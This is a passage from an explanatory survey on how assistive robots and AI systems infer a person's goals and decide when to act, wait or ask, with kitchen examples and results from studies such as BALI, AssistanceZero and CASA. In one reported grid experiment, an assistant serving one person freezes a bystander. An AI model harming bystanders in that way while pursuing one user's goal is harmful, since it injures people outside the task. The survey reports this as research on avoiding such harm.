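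However, Krakovna and colleagues show that the basic version of this reward can give the agent an *interference incentive*, a reason to depart from a default such as doing nothing even when it has no task. For example, if the cook is about to crack the last egg, a robot rewarded for keeping every egg recipe possible could earn more reward by taking the egg away.

If the robot compares the future with what would have happened if it had done nothing, it no longer has that reason, because the cook would have used the egg anyway. But this comparison only gives the robot a reason to preserve options, which is different from helping. In the house with eight rooms, the robot has a reason not to close an open door but no reason to open a closed one, whereas empowerment gives it both reasons.

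The methods can also differ in whose options count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes attainable utility preservation, a 2020 method by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, as a way to preserve the agent's own ability to satisfy extra objectives. A robot could keep its own ability to boil water while blocking the person's way to the kettle.

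### One person's options and another's

Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang and colleagues tested this in small grids with an assistant, the person it served and a bystander. The assistant could move boxes, and in one version it could also freeze the bystander for three steps. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level under a randomly acting assistant. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment relative to that baseline.

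| What the assistant could do | Trained for empowerment | Trained to infer the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowerment often harmed the bystander, but goal inference was no better in the first two versions and significantly worse in the other two. Any assistant that serves only one person can therefore harm bystanders, whether or not it uses empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the person's inferred goal. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because moving it didn't benefit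 the person it served.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the bystander's empowerment and that of the person it served. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the served person's empowerment had harmed the bystander. Training on the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the person the assistant served got significantly less reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues know of no objective way to choose the weights. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as more people share the space.

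## When to act, wait or ask

In most of the kitchen examples so far, the robot had to act on what it already believed. Often it can first learn more by asking the person or watching them a little longer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the robot would do differently afterwards and how much is lost by the delay.

### What an answer is worth

If the robot knew the goal, it would fetch the tea set for tea, boil water for coffee or soup, and clear the counter for the salad. These actions save 10, 5, 5 and 2 minutes, an average of 6.7 minutes when weighted by the probabilities of the goals. Without that knowledge, the robot's best action is boiling water, which saves 4.4 minutes on average. The difference, 2.3 minutes, is the *value of information*:

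value of information = Σ P(g) × [max over a of U(a, g)] − max over a of [Σ P(g) × U(a, g)]

If asking takes one minute, the robot can expect to save 6.7 − 1 = 5.7 minutes by asking, so it should ask. If asking takes three minutes, it can expect to save only 3.7 minutes, so it should boil water without asking.

Most questions settle only part of the uncertainty. The table compares the value of four yes-or-no questions with that of a full answer, before subtracting the penalty for asking. The last column gives the average reduction in the entropy of the goal.

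| Question | Average minutes saved after the answer | Value of the answer (minutes) | Uncertainty removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are you making? | 6.7 | 2.3 | 1.85 |
| Do you want tea? | 6.4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Do you want coffee? | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Do you want salad? | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| Do you want soup? | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.72 |

Asking about tea is almost as useful as learning the person's exact goal, because tea is the only goal for which another action is much better than boiling water. Asking about soup is useless, because the robot would boil water whatever the answer. But the soup question removes more uncertainty than the salad question, so a robot that asks the question that reduces its uncertainty most can waste the person's time.

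The same reasoning applies to watching. In the earlier example, soup and salad became the most likely goals when the person opened the fridge. But boiling water is the best action whether the person opens the fridge or the cupboard. A robot that can act only once therefore gains nothing by waiting to see which one they open, even though seeing it would greatly change the robot's belief about the person's goal.

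Unreliable answers are worth less. If the person gives the wrong answer to the tea question with probability ε, perhaps because they misheard it, the answer is worth 2.0 − 5.6ε minutes. When one answer in five is wrong, that is about 0.9 minutes, so the robot should not ask if asking takes a minute. If more than about 36% of answers are wrong, the robot should boil water whatever the person says.

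### Working while the answer is on its way

The robot can keep helping after it asks a question. Suppose the question takes half a minute of the person's attention and they need another two and a half minutes to reply, for a total of three minutes. The robot could boil water while it waits. If the person then says they want tea, fetching the tea set saves another three minutes. If they want something else, the robot does nothing more.

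| Plan | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|
| Ask, and stand idle until the answer comes | 3.7 |
| Boil water and never ask | 4.4 |
| Ask, and boil water while waiting | 5.1 |

The third plan saves 4.4 minutes by boiling water and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 minutes by fetching the tea set when the answer is tea, minus 0.5 for the question. Fetching the tea set without an answer would save nothing on average, because the three minutes it saves for tea offset the two minutes it wastes for every other goal. The answer now saves 1.2 minutes instead of 2.3, since boiling water has already provided some of the benefit. But the deduction for asking is also much smaller, so the question is now worth asking when it wasn't before.

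An assistant that first learns the goal and only then starts helping can't follow the third plan. While it is learning, it has no reason to boil water, because it values actions in that phase only for the information they provide. Once it starts helping, it treats its estimate of the goal as final. Separating the two phases does little harm if the answer comes at once or if no step is useful for several goals. Otherwise, the assistant wastes time it could have spent on shared steps.

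Learning beforehand can also burden the person. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) points out that demonstrations are often tedious to give, and that untrained users can't be expected to keep adjusting a reward function. It describes an assistant that instead learned to work out which fruit its partner wanted by interacting with them. After training with a simulated partner, the assistant could also do this with people.

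### Planning with later evidence in view

To choose between acting, waiting and asking, a planner has to predict what it will know later. In the example with the tea and coffee tins, QMDP kept waiting while the person read a newspaper, because it assumes that the goal will be known one step later. A planner that anticipates evidence would predict that watching the person read for longer wouldn't change its belief about the goal, so it would ask.

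If the person is walking towards the tins, waiting 0.1 minutes might reveal which drink they want and save the 0.5 minutes that asking takes. If the chance of this is r, waiting saves 0.5r minutes on average and takes 0.1, so waiting first is better than asking immediately when r is above 0.2.

The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues plans with later evidence in view, on a much larger scale. Its training method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. In those games, the program knows the rules and what counts as winning. The building assistant knows neither which house the person wants nor what they will do next, so a neural network predicts both. To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible futures:

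1. It picks an action of its own that looks promising or that the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a possible action by the person from the network's predictions.
3. It adds both actions to the history, and the network predicts the house again from this longer history.
4. It uses these predictions to estimate the reward for the two actions.
5. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that the search hasn't seen before. The network then estimates how much reward will follow.

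The assistant favors the actions that the search chose most often. Because the network revises its predictions in the third step, the assistant can take into account that an action may be more valuable after the person's next move than now. Unlike QMDP, it doesn't assume that this move will remove all uncertainty about the person's goal.

For each location in the building area, the network gives a probability for each of ten block types, including air, so the assistant doesn't need a list of possible houses. A correct block earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, so a block with probability p of being correct has an expected immediate reward of 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.5. If several plausible houses have the same wall, the assistant can start building it without knowing which house the person wants.

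Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed or broke were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even after they adjusted the reward and the training, the PPO assistant built only 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. An AssistanceZero assistant without memory of earlier actions built essentially none of it. The fully trained AssistanceZero assistant did equally well when it chose actions without search, so search seems to have mattered mainly during training.

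In another comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict the builder's actions and let it act only when it was very sure what the builder would do next. This assistant built 2.3% of the house and saved a simulated builder about five of 245 actions. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and saved about 66. The two assistants learned in different ways, so the difference in caution can't explain the whole gap.

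Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human.

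The assistant couldn't ask questions, but people could correct it. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The assistant learned from the correction what it could otherwise have learned by asking. This is a reasonable way to learn in Minecraft, where the pair can remove a wrong block in one action, but a poor one when the action can't be undone, such as cracking somebody's last egg.

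### Questions during a shared task

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a method that gives a robot a rule for when to interrupt while it and a person take turns preparing a meal. The person states a preference, such as "something healthy", and starts cooking. A language model proposes possible dishes and scores how well each one fits the person's words and actions. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and favors actions that fit many of the plausible dishes and preferences.

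Before choosing an action, the robot decides whether to ask a question. It asks if

H(P) > C(t) × log n

H(P) is the entropy of the robot's belief, n is the number of plausible dishes, and C(t) is the penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest right after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which makes the robot less likely to ask several questions in a row. The highest possible entropy for n dishes is log n, so the robot asks when H(P)/log n, its uncertainty as a share of the maximum, exceeds C(t). In the kitchen, that share is 1.85/2, or 92%.

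The rule doesn't account for whether the answer would change what the robot does. If coffee and soup were the only possible goals and equally likely, uncertainty would be highest and the robot would be most inclined to ask, even though it should boil water either way.

To choose a question, BALI estimates how much each one would reduce entropy, treating all answers as equally likely for simplicity. In the kitchen, this gives the soup question 1.14 bits and the tea question 1.12. The robot would therefore ask about the soup, which would save no time, even though asking about the tea would save two minutes.

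Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated sessions with 30 recipes, which took about 23 steps on average. The robot didn't know the list of recipes. The table gives the number of unneeded steps per meal and how often the robot's first guess, or one of its first three, was the right dish.

| Method | Unneeded steps | First guess right | In the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56% | 87% |
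| Large language model alone | 11.4 | 45% | 75% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% | 87% |
| GOOD (2025 version) | 13.4 | 57% | 90% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% | 98% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% | 99% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 79% | 99% |

Most of the improvement came before the robot asked anything. Without questions, BALI took fewer than half as many unneeded steps as GOOD, although its first guess was hardly better. This fits the case for hedging, because GOOD acted on its most probable dish, while BALI considered several dishes when choosing actions and planned ahead. The comparison isn't a clean test of hedging, because BALI also used the person's actions as evidence and GOOD used only their words.

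Asking questions made the robot's first guess much more accurate but saved relatively few steps. The robot asked an average of 1.94 questions per meal and avoided 0.8 to 1.8 unneeded steps, depending on the model, so each question saved less than one step on average. Asking may still be worthwhile, because answering a question can be much quicker than undoing a mistake such as adding the wrong ingredient. However, the step counts don't include the time and attention that answering takes.

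In another test, the robot knew all 30 recipes and many ways of preparing each one. When it asked no questions, its first guess was right only 68% of the time, but it took just 0.12 unneeded steps per meal. Asking 1.23 questions per meal eliminated those steps, but the questions were mostly about recipe differences that would hardly have affected its actions.

The robot also had to take a cooking step on every turn because it couldn't choose to wait. This probably increased the number of unneeded steps for all the methods, since a robot with no good option still had to act. The results therefore can't show when a robot should wait instead of asking.

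Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a real robot arm with three people from their research group. In one trial, a person fetched vegetables that could have been for several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and when they chose the bowl, it helped make a salad. It made one mistake, pouring oil into the bowl. Three trials are too few to show how people feel about being asked.

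Planning also caused a delay. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to plan each step, so if it takes half the steps in a meal of average length, the person waits about two and a half minutes in total. A robot this slow may delay the person more by deciding whether a question is worth asking than by asking it.

### When the person's next move is the answer

Sometimes a person can reveal their goal without stopping to answer a question. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) studies tasks in which the person's next useful action can also signal their goal.

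In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. They have stacked two blocks, and each will place one more. The side shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the mixed shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect block loses one. Suppose the person wants the side shape, but the robot gives it a probability of 0.2.

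The person puts a block at the side. If the robot interprets this as the action of someone working alone, it reasons that a person building the side shape had to do this, while a person building the mixed shape would do it half the time. The probability of the side shape rises from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape.

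The person can't prevent this, because putting their own block on top would also ruin the side shape. The same problem occurs whenever the robot initially gives the side shape a probability below one third, even if it assumes that people are perfectly efficient.

In the proposed method, the robot considers how the person would act if they expected a simple robot that usually chooses the action it considers best but sometimes makes a mistake. With a moderate level of mistakes, the person's expected points are as follows.

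| Person's move | Wants the side shape | Wants the mixed shape |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Put a block on top | -0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the mixed shape now has a reason to put their block on top. That rules out the side shape, so the simple robot is more likely to do its part correctly. Someone who wants the side shape still puts their block at the side. Once the robot takes this into account, it can infer from a block at the side that the person wants the side shape, and complete it.

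The paper proves that this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if a task meets two conditions. Each goal must have at least one action that a careful person would choose only for that goal, and choosing it must not reduce what the pair can achieve. The person's first move then reveals the goal, so QMDP's assumption that the goal will soon be known becomes true. An algorithm can check both conditions about as fast as it could plan for a known goal.

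In many kitchen tasks, the most useful first step would not show what the person wants. If making coffee and making soup both start with filling the kettle, the person would have to do something less useful to show which one they want, and asking them might take less effort.

The result also requires people to choose the best move every time. If they choose less reliably, with β = 5 in the efficiency formula, the probability of the side shape in this example rises to about 0.71, still high enough for the robot to respond correctly. With β = 1, it rises only to about 0.31, and the robot builds the wrong shape. The paper checks its results only in calculations for this block example, not with real people.

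### Language models that answer too soon

Language-model assistants can ask questions in ordinary language, but they often guess instead. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much guessing hurts the assistants' answers. They split complete instructions for six kinds of tasks, including writing code and database queries, into fragments. A simulated user revealed at most one fragment per turn.

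One task is about a boy preparing for a snowball fight. The first fragment contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready. Later fragments add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, which suggests three hours. The last fragment adds that two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to revise its answer.

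Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Average performance was 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in fragments. Performance fell even in conversations with only two turns. The models' best results were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst results grew much larger. They could often still do the task, but much less reliably.

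Laban and colleagues trace the drop partly to long replies in which models propose complete solutions too early. The models fill in missing details with incorrect assumptions, then rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. An early guess didn't have to do harm, because a conversation continued after a wrong answer as long as the user had fragments left to reveal. A model could have guessed on every turn and discarded each wrong guess, as the Minecraft assistant did when it removed its extra blocks.

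The experiment is stronger evidence against keeping early guesses than for asking questions. The simulated user kept supplying fragments whether or not the model asked for them, so asking gained the model little. A real user might not mention the melting snowballs unless the model asked. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, because every simulated user eventually provided all the necessary information. Models released since May 2025 may also behave differently.

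Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models on whole conversations instead of single replies. One model would play a person with a task, and another, which is given the task, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. This would encourage the assistant to ask about missing details. They haven't tested this proposal. The training would also need to penalize unnecessary questions, because an assistant judged only on the finished task could keep asking them without lowering its score, and the person would have to answer each one.

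## When the list or the model of the person is wrong

Whether the assistant acts, waits or asks depends on the goals it has listed and on its model of how people pursue them. The expected-value rule averages over the listed goals, maximin uses the worst case among them, and most questions help the assistant choose between them. If the person wants something that isn't on the list, that goal doesn't affect any of these calculations.

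### How a wrong goal becomes nearly certain

Suppose the person has come into the kitchen to water a plant, and the robot's list contains only tea, coffee, soup and salad. At each step, the person could do four things. The actions they take, such as carrying a can to the sink, are unlikely under every listed goal. Each has probability 0.10 under tea, 0.05 under coffee or soup, and 0.02 under salad. The second column of the table shows how the robot's belief changes. The last two columns show the same calculation with a "none of these" candidate on the list.

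| Actions seen | Tea, listed goals only | Tea, with "none of these" on the list | "None of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Without the extra candidate, the robot is 96% sure of tea after five actions, although someone making tea would do those five things only once in 100,000 times. Each update rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which hides how badly all four goals fit. The robot fetches the tea set, expecting to save about 9.5 minutes, but it delays the person, who has to move the tea set out of the way. Hedging wouldn't have prevented this kind of problem. At the start, the robot would have boiled water because that suits three of the four listed goals, but filling the kettle would have occupied the tap the person needed.

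In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) produced the same effect with a simulated robot arm. The arm had two goals on its list, and they gave it a perfectly efficient path to a third. The path passed near one of the listed goals, and the probability the robot assigned to that goal quickly rose to 1. A robot that shared control according to this probability would then have left the person with no control.

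Other common measures of confidence have the same weakness. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) defines confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, and uses it to determine how much the robot helps. In the plant example, that difference is 0.94 after five actions.

Averaging over goals also limits where the robot can settle. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) examines a robot that chooses the best action on average across a list of goals. When there are no obstacles, the robot moves towards the average of the goals' locations, weighted by their probabilities, and the person can shift that point only by changing the probabilities. The average always lies between the listed goals. If only the cup and the bowl are on the list and the person wants a spoon at the far end of the table,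 steering cannot make the robot settle at the spoon.

### Noticing that nothing fits

The "none of these" candidate in the table stands for a person whose goal the robot doesn't know. It gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.25. Because this is higher than tea's 0.10, the candidate becomes more likely relative to tea with every action, and after three actions it is the most likely entry on the list. GOOD, the method that builds its list from conversation, also keeps a placeholder for other goals.

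The placeholder for an unlisted goal has no payoffs, so the designer has to supply them. A designer could assume that, under such a goal, waiting is harmless and any other action delays the person by two minutes. The robot would then wait after five actions. At the start, it would still boil water, but the expected saving would be 4.1 minutes instead of 4.4.

A placeholder like this detects only goals that look quite different from the listed ones. Suppose that when someone is making tea, each expected action has a probability of 0.7 and each unexpected one has a probability of 0.10. In the long run, "none of these" becomes more probable than tea only if more than about half of the person's actions are unexpected. The robot therefore keeps helping a slightly clumsy tea-maker, but it also fails to notice an unlisted goal that shares most of its steps with making tea.

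Zurek and colleagues instead measure how well each goal fits on its own. Their system, CASA, estimates β, the person's assumed efficiency, separately for each goal:

β = (t × k) / (2 × (λ + wasted effort))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of independent directions in each movement, and λ is a constant. Wasted effort is the extra effort the person's path would take, if finished as well as possible from here, compared with the best path from the start. The person keeps a share of control equal to 1/β, or full control if β is below 1. With k = 2 and λ = 1, ten steps with a wasted effort of 1 give β = 5, so the robot supplies 80% of the movement. If the wasted effort is 19, β is 0.5 and the robot leaves the person in full control. When β is low for every goal, CASA treats the person's goal as missing from the list and asks for demonstrations of it.

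Eleven people tested CASA in a simulator, using a keyboard to move the arm. When the goal or task was missing from the list, people using CASA needed significantly less effort and stayed closer to the intended path than people using an ordinary predict-then-act system. They did about as well as people with no help, which is the best CASA can do before it has learned the new goal. When the goal was on the list, CASA was not noticeably worse than the ordinary system, and both were much better than no help.

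In the pouring task, the ordinary system moved more smoothly than the other methods, but Zurek and colleagues report that it forced people towards the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. A designer who measured only smoothness would have rated it best.

### When a wrong goal explains the evidence well

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied people who pushed a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. The robot estimated the probability that something on its list of possible preferences explained the push. It scaled how much it learned from the push by that probability, so it ignored a push that nothing on the list could explain.

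In a study, 12 people each did several tasks. In one task, they had to correct the cup's angle, but the robot knew nothing about angles. A robot that learned from every push interpreted these corrections as preferences about the cup's height. The new method gave significantly lower regret in such cases, and about the same regret when the robot did know about the relevant feature. However, the robot first needed practice data in which the researchers had labeled each push as explainable or not.

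Two of their other tests show what the method can miss. In one, people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from their own body, which wasn't on the robot's list. Some of their paths also kept the cup away from a laptop, which was on the list, and the robot became highly confident that they were protecting the laptop. No test of fit can catch this error from those paths alone, because the wrong explanation fits them. When people kept the cup away from their body but ignored the laptop, the robot's confidence fell again.

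The opposite error occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table. That preference was on the list, but the robot's model predicted that the cup would drop to the table immediately, and most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore fit poorly, and the robot needed several to identify the preference. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people move. Proposing new goals helps only when a goal is missing.

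### Choices the person didn't have

An assistant can list every goal correctly and still be wrong about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a larger, cheaper packet concludes that they like paying more for fewer peanuts.

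Suppose the person in the kitchen wants tea, but the tea tin is hidden behind the flour, so they take down the coffee tin to look behind it. The robot considers only tea and coffee, and starts with odds of four to three in favor of tea. If it assumes that the person could have taken either tin, and that people take the one they want 88% of the time, its probability that the person wants coffee rises from 0.43 to 0.85. If it knew that the person could reach only the coffee, that probability wouldn't change.

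Freedman, Shah and Dragan simulated such errors in small grids with lava. They compared each robot with one that knew the person's real options. In every class of error they tested, the median regret was zero, because a slightly wrong belief usually led to the same behavior. The averages were very different:

| Error | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| The robot misses some options and imagines others, but knows the best one, which the person really has | -0.001 | 1.2 |
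| The robot knows all the person's options but also imagines a better one | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| The robot misses some of the person's options and imagines a better one | 2.059 | 24.7 |

In the worst class, the best path available to the person could be the worst on the robot's list. In one example, a person took a long route through lava because their only alternative was slightly worse. The robot knew of shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted a long route with a lot of lava.

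The suggested remedy is for the robot to assume that people have many options, because the worst class of error occurs only when the robot has missed some. But this wouldn't help with the peanuts or the hidden tin, where the robot already assumes too many options. It also makes the robot less certain in some cases where its original assumptions were right. The sets of options in the simulations were mostly chosen at random, so the results don't show how often each error occurs with real people.

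### People who plan badly

People also make consistent mistakes. Someone who always expects more guests than come will take out too many cups, and an assistant that assumes they act efficiently will plan for too many guests. The assistant needs to know what kind of mistake to expect, as it does with people who are still learning which option is good.

De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, describe an assistant that infers a person's bias and goal together. It only gives advice, and the person makes the final decision. The probability that the person switches from their own choice to the advice is:

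P(switch) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (value of the advice − value of their own choice)))

Both values are as the person sees them, so someone with a bias may reject good advice. The assistant has to find useful advice that this person is likely to accept.

In one experiment, a simulated manager decided how much of three products to make each day and consistently overestimated or underestimated demand. Working alone, the manager earned an average of 123.7. An assistant that watched for a while, inferred the goal and the bias, and then took over earned 165.6. With advice from an assistant, the manager earned 185.5, close to the 187.6 that full automation would earn if it knew the true goal.

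In another experiment, simulated tourists planned a day trip, and about half of them refused to consider any sight over 500 meters from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared the assistant with two others, one that assumed every tourist had this habit and one that assumed none did. Both did significantly worse than the assistant after 11 interactions.

But learning about the bias takes time. When the simulated manager could make only a few decisions, the best approach was to automate immediately without observing the manager. The assistant also had the right kind of bias on its list from the start, and a bias missing from the list could cause the same problem as a missing goal. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test the assistant with a wrong model of the person's decisions, and all their participants were simulated. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing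 behavior alone isn't always enough to distinguish a person's biases from their goals.

### Goals that change midway

Most of the methods assume that the person keeps the same goal. If the goal changes, strong evidence for the old goal makes the method slow to recognize the new one. Suppose a cup and a bowl are on opposite sides of a robot hand, and a step towards an object is 7.4 times as likely if the person wants that object. If the person changes their mind after ten steps towards the cup, they have to take ten steps towards the bowl before the two goals are equally likely again. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* notes that this delay has no upper limit, because it grows with the time spent on the first goal.

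A simple remedy is to assume a small chance that the goal changes at each step. With a 1% chance, the bowl becomes the likelier goal after three steps instead of eleven. But when the goal hasn't changed, the assistant reacts too strongly to mistakes. One clumsy step lowers its belief in the cup from above 0.99 to 0.92, a belief that would hardly move without the remedy.

This remedy treats all past actions alike, although some may still be useful for the new goal. Chopped fruit, for instance, is useful for a smoothie and for a parfait. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, developed a cooking robot that keeps up to three possible versions of what the person has done towards their current goal. Each version leaves out some past actions that may no longer matter. The robot works as follows:

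1. After each action by the person, it adds the action to every version.
2. It checks whether each version fits a known way of making at least one recipe.
3. If none of the versions fits, it concludes that the person has changed their mind.
4. It builds new versions from the person's past actions, dropping those that are useful for the fewest recipes first, until what remains fits some recipe along with the latest action.
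5. It looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits many of the remaining recipes.

The last step also helps the robot identify the new goal. In these tests nobody repeats an action, so once the robot has done the steps the recipes share, the person is left with the ones that distinguish them.

Ghose and colleagues simulated people who switched from one recipe to another, covering all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. Some of these people also made mistakes at 10% of their steps. With the new method, the robot stopped making wrong guesses earlier than it did with a 2018 method by Jain and Argall, which allows for the goal to change at each step, or with two methods for fixed goals. When the goal didn't change, the new method and the 2018 method both settled on the right recipe about halfway through, so tracking several versions didn't noticeably delay recognition.

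In a test with a real robot, one of the researchers started making a berry smoothie, then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon identified the new goal as a fruit parfait, while the 2018 method had trouble identifying it until the final step. This was a single demonstration by someone who knew the system.

The robot took 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action, and each simulated person changed their mind only once. The method also requires a complete list of recipes. If someone switched to a dish that wasn't on it, the robot would detect that no listed recipe fitted their actions, then look for one that explained some of them. It would probably find one, which would bring back the problem of the plant.

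### Help that looks like evidence

When a robot counts its own movements as evidence about the person's goal, its confidence can grow very quickly. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.55 to the cup and 0.45 to the bowl, then moves the hand one step towards the cup. If it counts this step as the person's choice, the cup's probability rises to 0.90. Two more steps raise it to 0.998, although the person hasn't touched the joystick.

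*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses a formula that allows a mild version of this loop:

confidence in a goal = 0.3 × (agreement with the person's command) + 0.7 × exp(−distance to the goal)

Suppose one goal is one unit to the left of the hand, another is one unit to the right, and the person gives no command. Both goals score 0.26. If the robot moves half a unit to the left, the left goal scores 0.42 and the right one 0.16. The person can still reverse this with a full push to the right, which adds 0.3 to the right goal's score and subtracts 0.3 from the left's. The paper's weights were chosen after a small pilot study, partly so that people could correct the robot. The loop is more dangerous for people who can push only weakly, who may also be the ones who need the robot most.

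If the assistant updated only on the person's inputs, as the robot arm of Javdani and colleagues and the CLIPS system do, its belief that the person wants the cup would stay at 0.55 until the person moved the joystick. This approach loses some evidence, because the hand's position is a clue to the goal when the person moved it. The assistant also has to know which part of a movement was its own, which is easy with a joystick but harder when two people and a robot carry the same table.

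### People who go along with the help

Updating on the person's inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because help can change those inputs. Javdani and colleagues explicitly assume that people don't change their goals or actions in response to assistance. They contrast this with work by Nikolaidis and co-authors, who estimate how likely each person is to adopt the robot's goal. That approach is more general but takes too much computation to use for continuous movement.

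Suppose the robot considers the cup and the bowl equally likely, heads for the cup, and sees that the person doesn't resist. It assumes that 90% of people who want the cup would stay passive, compared with 20% of those who want the bowl, so it raises the probability that the person wants the cup to 0.82. But if half the people who want the bowl would give in, and the other half behave as the robot assumes, 60% of people who want the bowl would stay passive, and the probability should rise only to 0.60. If the person then accepts the cup, the robot records a correct guess, a short task and very little effort from the person.

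People often resist a wrong guess when they can see it. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), the robot displays its belief about the goal and takes more control the longer the person lets it work alone. Users put in more effort when the robot was wrong and let go when it was right. Passivity is better evidence of agreement when the robot shows its guess, because the person knows what they are agreeing to.

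*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) found that showing people the robot's guess made the guess match their goal more often and change less often. The robot inferred goals the same way with and without the display, so the improvement came from how people used the joystick. Participants were assigned goals, so the researchers could tell that the steadier guesses were also more accurate. In someone's home, where there is no assigned goal to check against, a steady guess might only mean that the person had stopped trying to correct the robot.

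### What the remedies cost when the list was right

Adding a "none of these" candidate barely reduces the robot's helpfulness when people behave roughly as expected. In the kitchen, it didn't change the robot's first action. But its effect depends on the designer's guesses about how someone whose goal isn't on the list behaves and how much harm the robot's help could do them. If these guesses are too cautious, the robot will also hold back from helping people whose goals are on the list.

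Reducing help when every candidate goal fits badly avoids guessing the rewards of an unknown goal. In the studies by Zurek and by Bobu, it had little or no measurable downside when the list was right. But both studies were small, and most participants were young people with a technical background. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very unsteady user could look like someone with a new goal. The robot would then withdraw its help from the person who most needed it, so asking for confirmation first would be safer.

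Proposing new goals is the only one of these remedies that can lead to full help with the missing goal. Fu and colleagues combine it with reduced help when the joystick input conflicts with every listed goal. Proposals require extra computation and make the list longer, and they may be wrong too, as in the test where GOOD's ranking was right only 33% of the time because the answer might not be listed. CASA learned new tasks more directly, but needed five demonstrations for each. Help with reaching the new goal then reduced effort without improving accuracy, while help with pouring had a clearer benefit. A more flexible set of hypotheses is also more likely to contain a wrong one that fits, as Bobu and colleagues point out, so each goal the assistant adds makes it a little harder to notice that another is missing.

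Favoring reversible steps doesn't depend on the assistant noticing that something is wrong. It limits the damage even when a wrong goal fits the evidence perfectly, as with the laptop, or when a random step misleads the assistant, as in Shen and colleagues' noise test. The drawback is that the assistant withholds help on steps that can't be undone. A robot that is 96% sure the person wants tea could still bring the tea set and leave the person to pour the water. If the person did want tea, they would have a few seconds' more work, and if they had come to water the plant, they could put the tea set aside.
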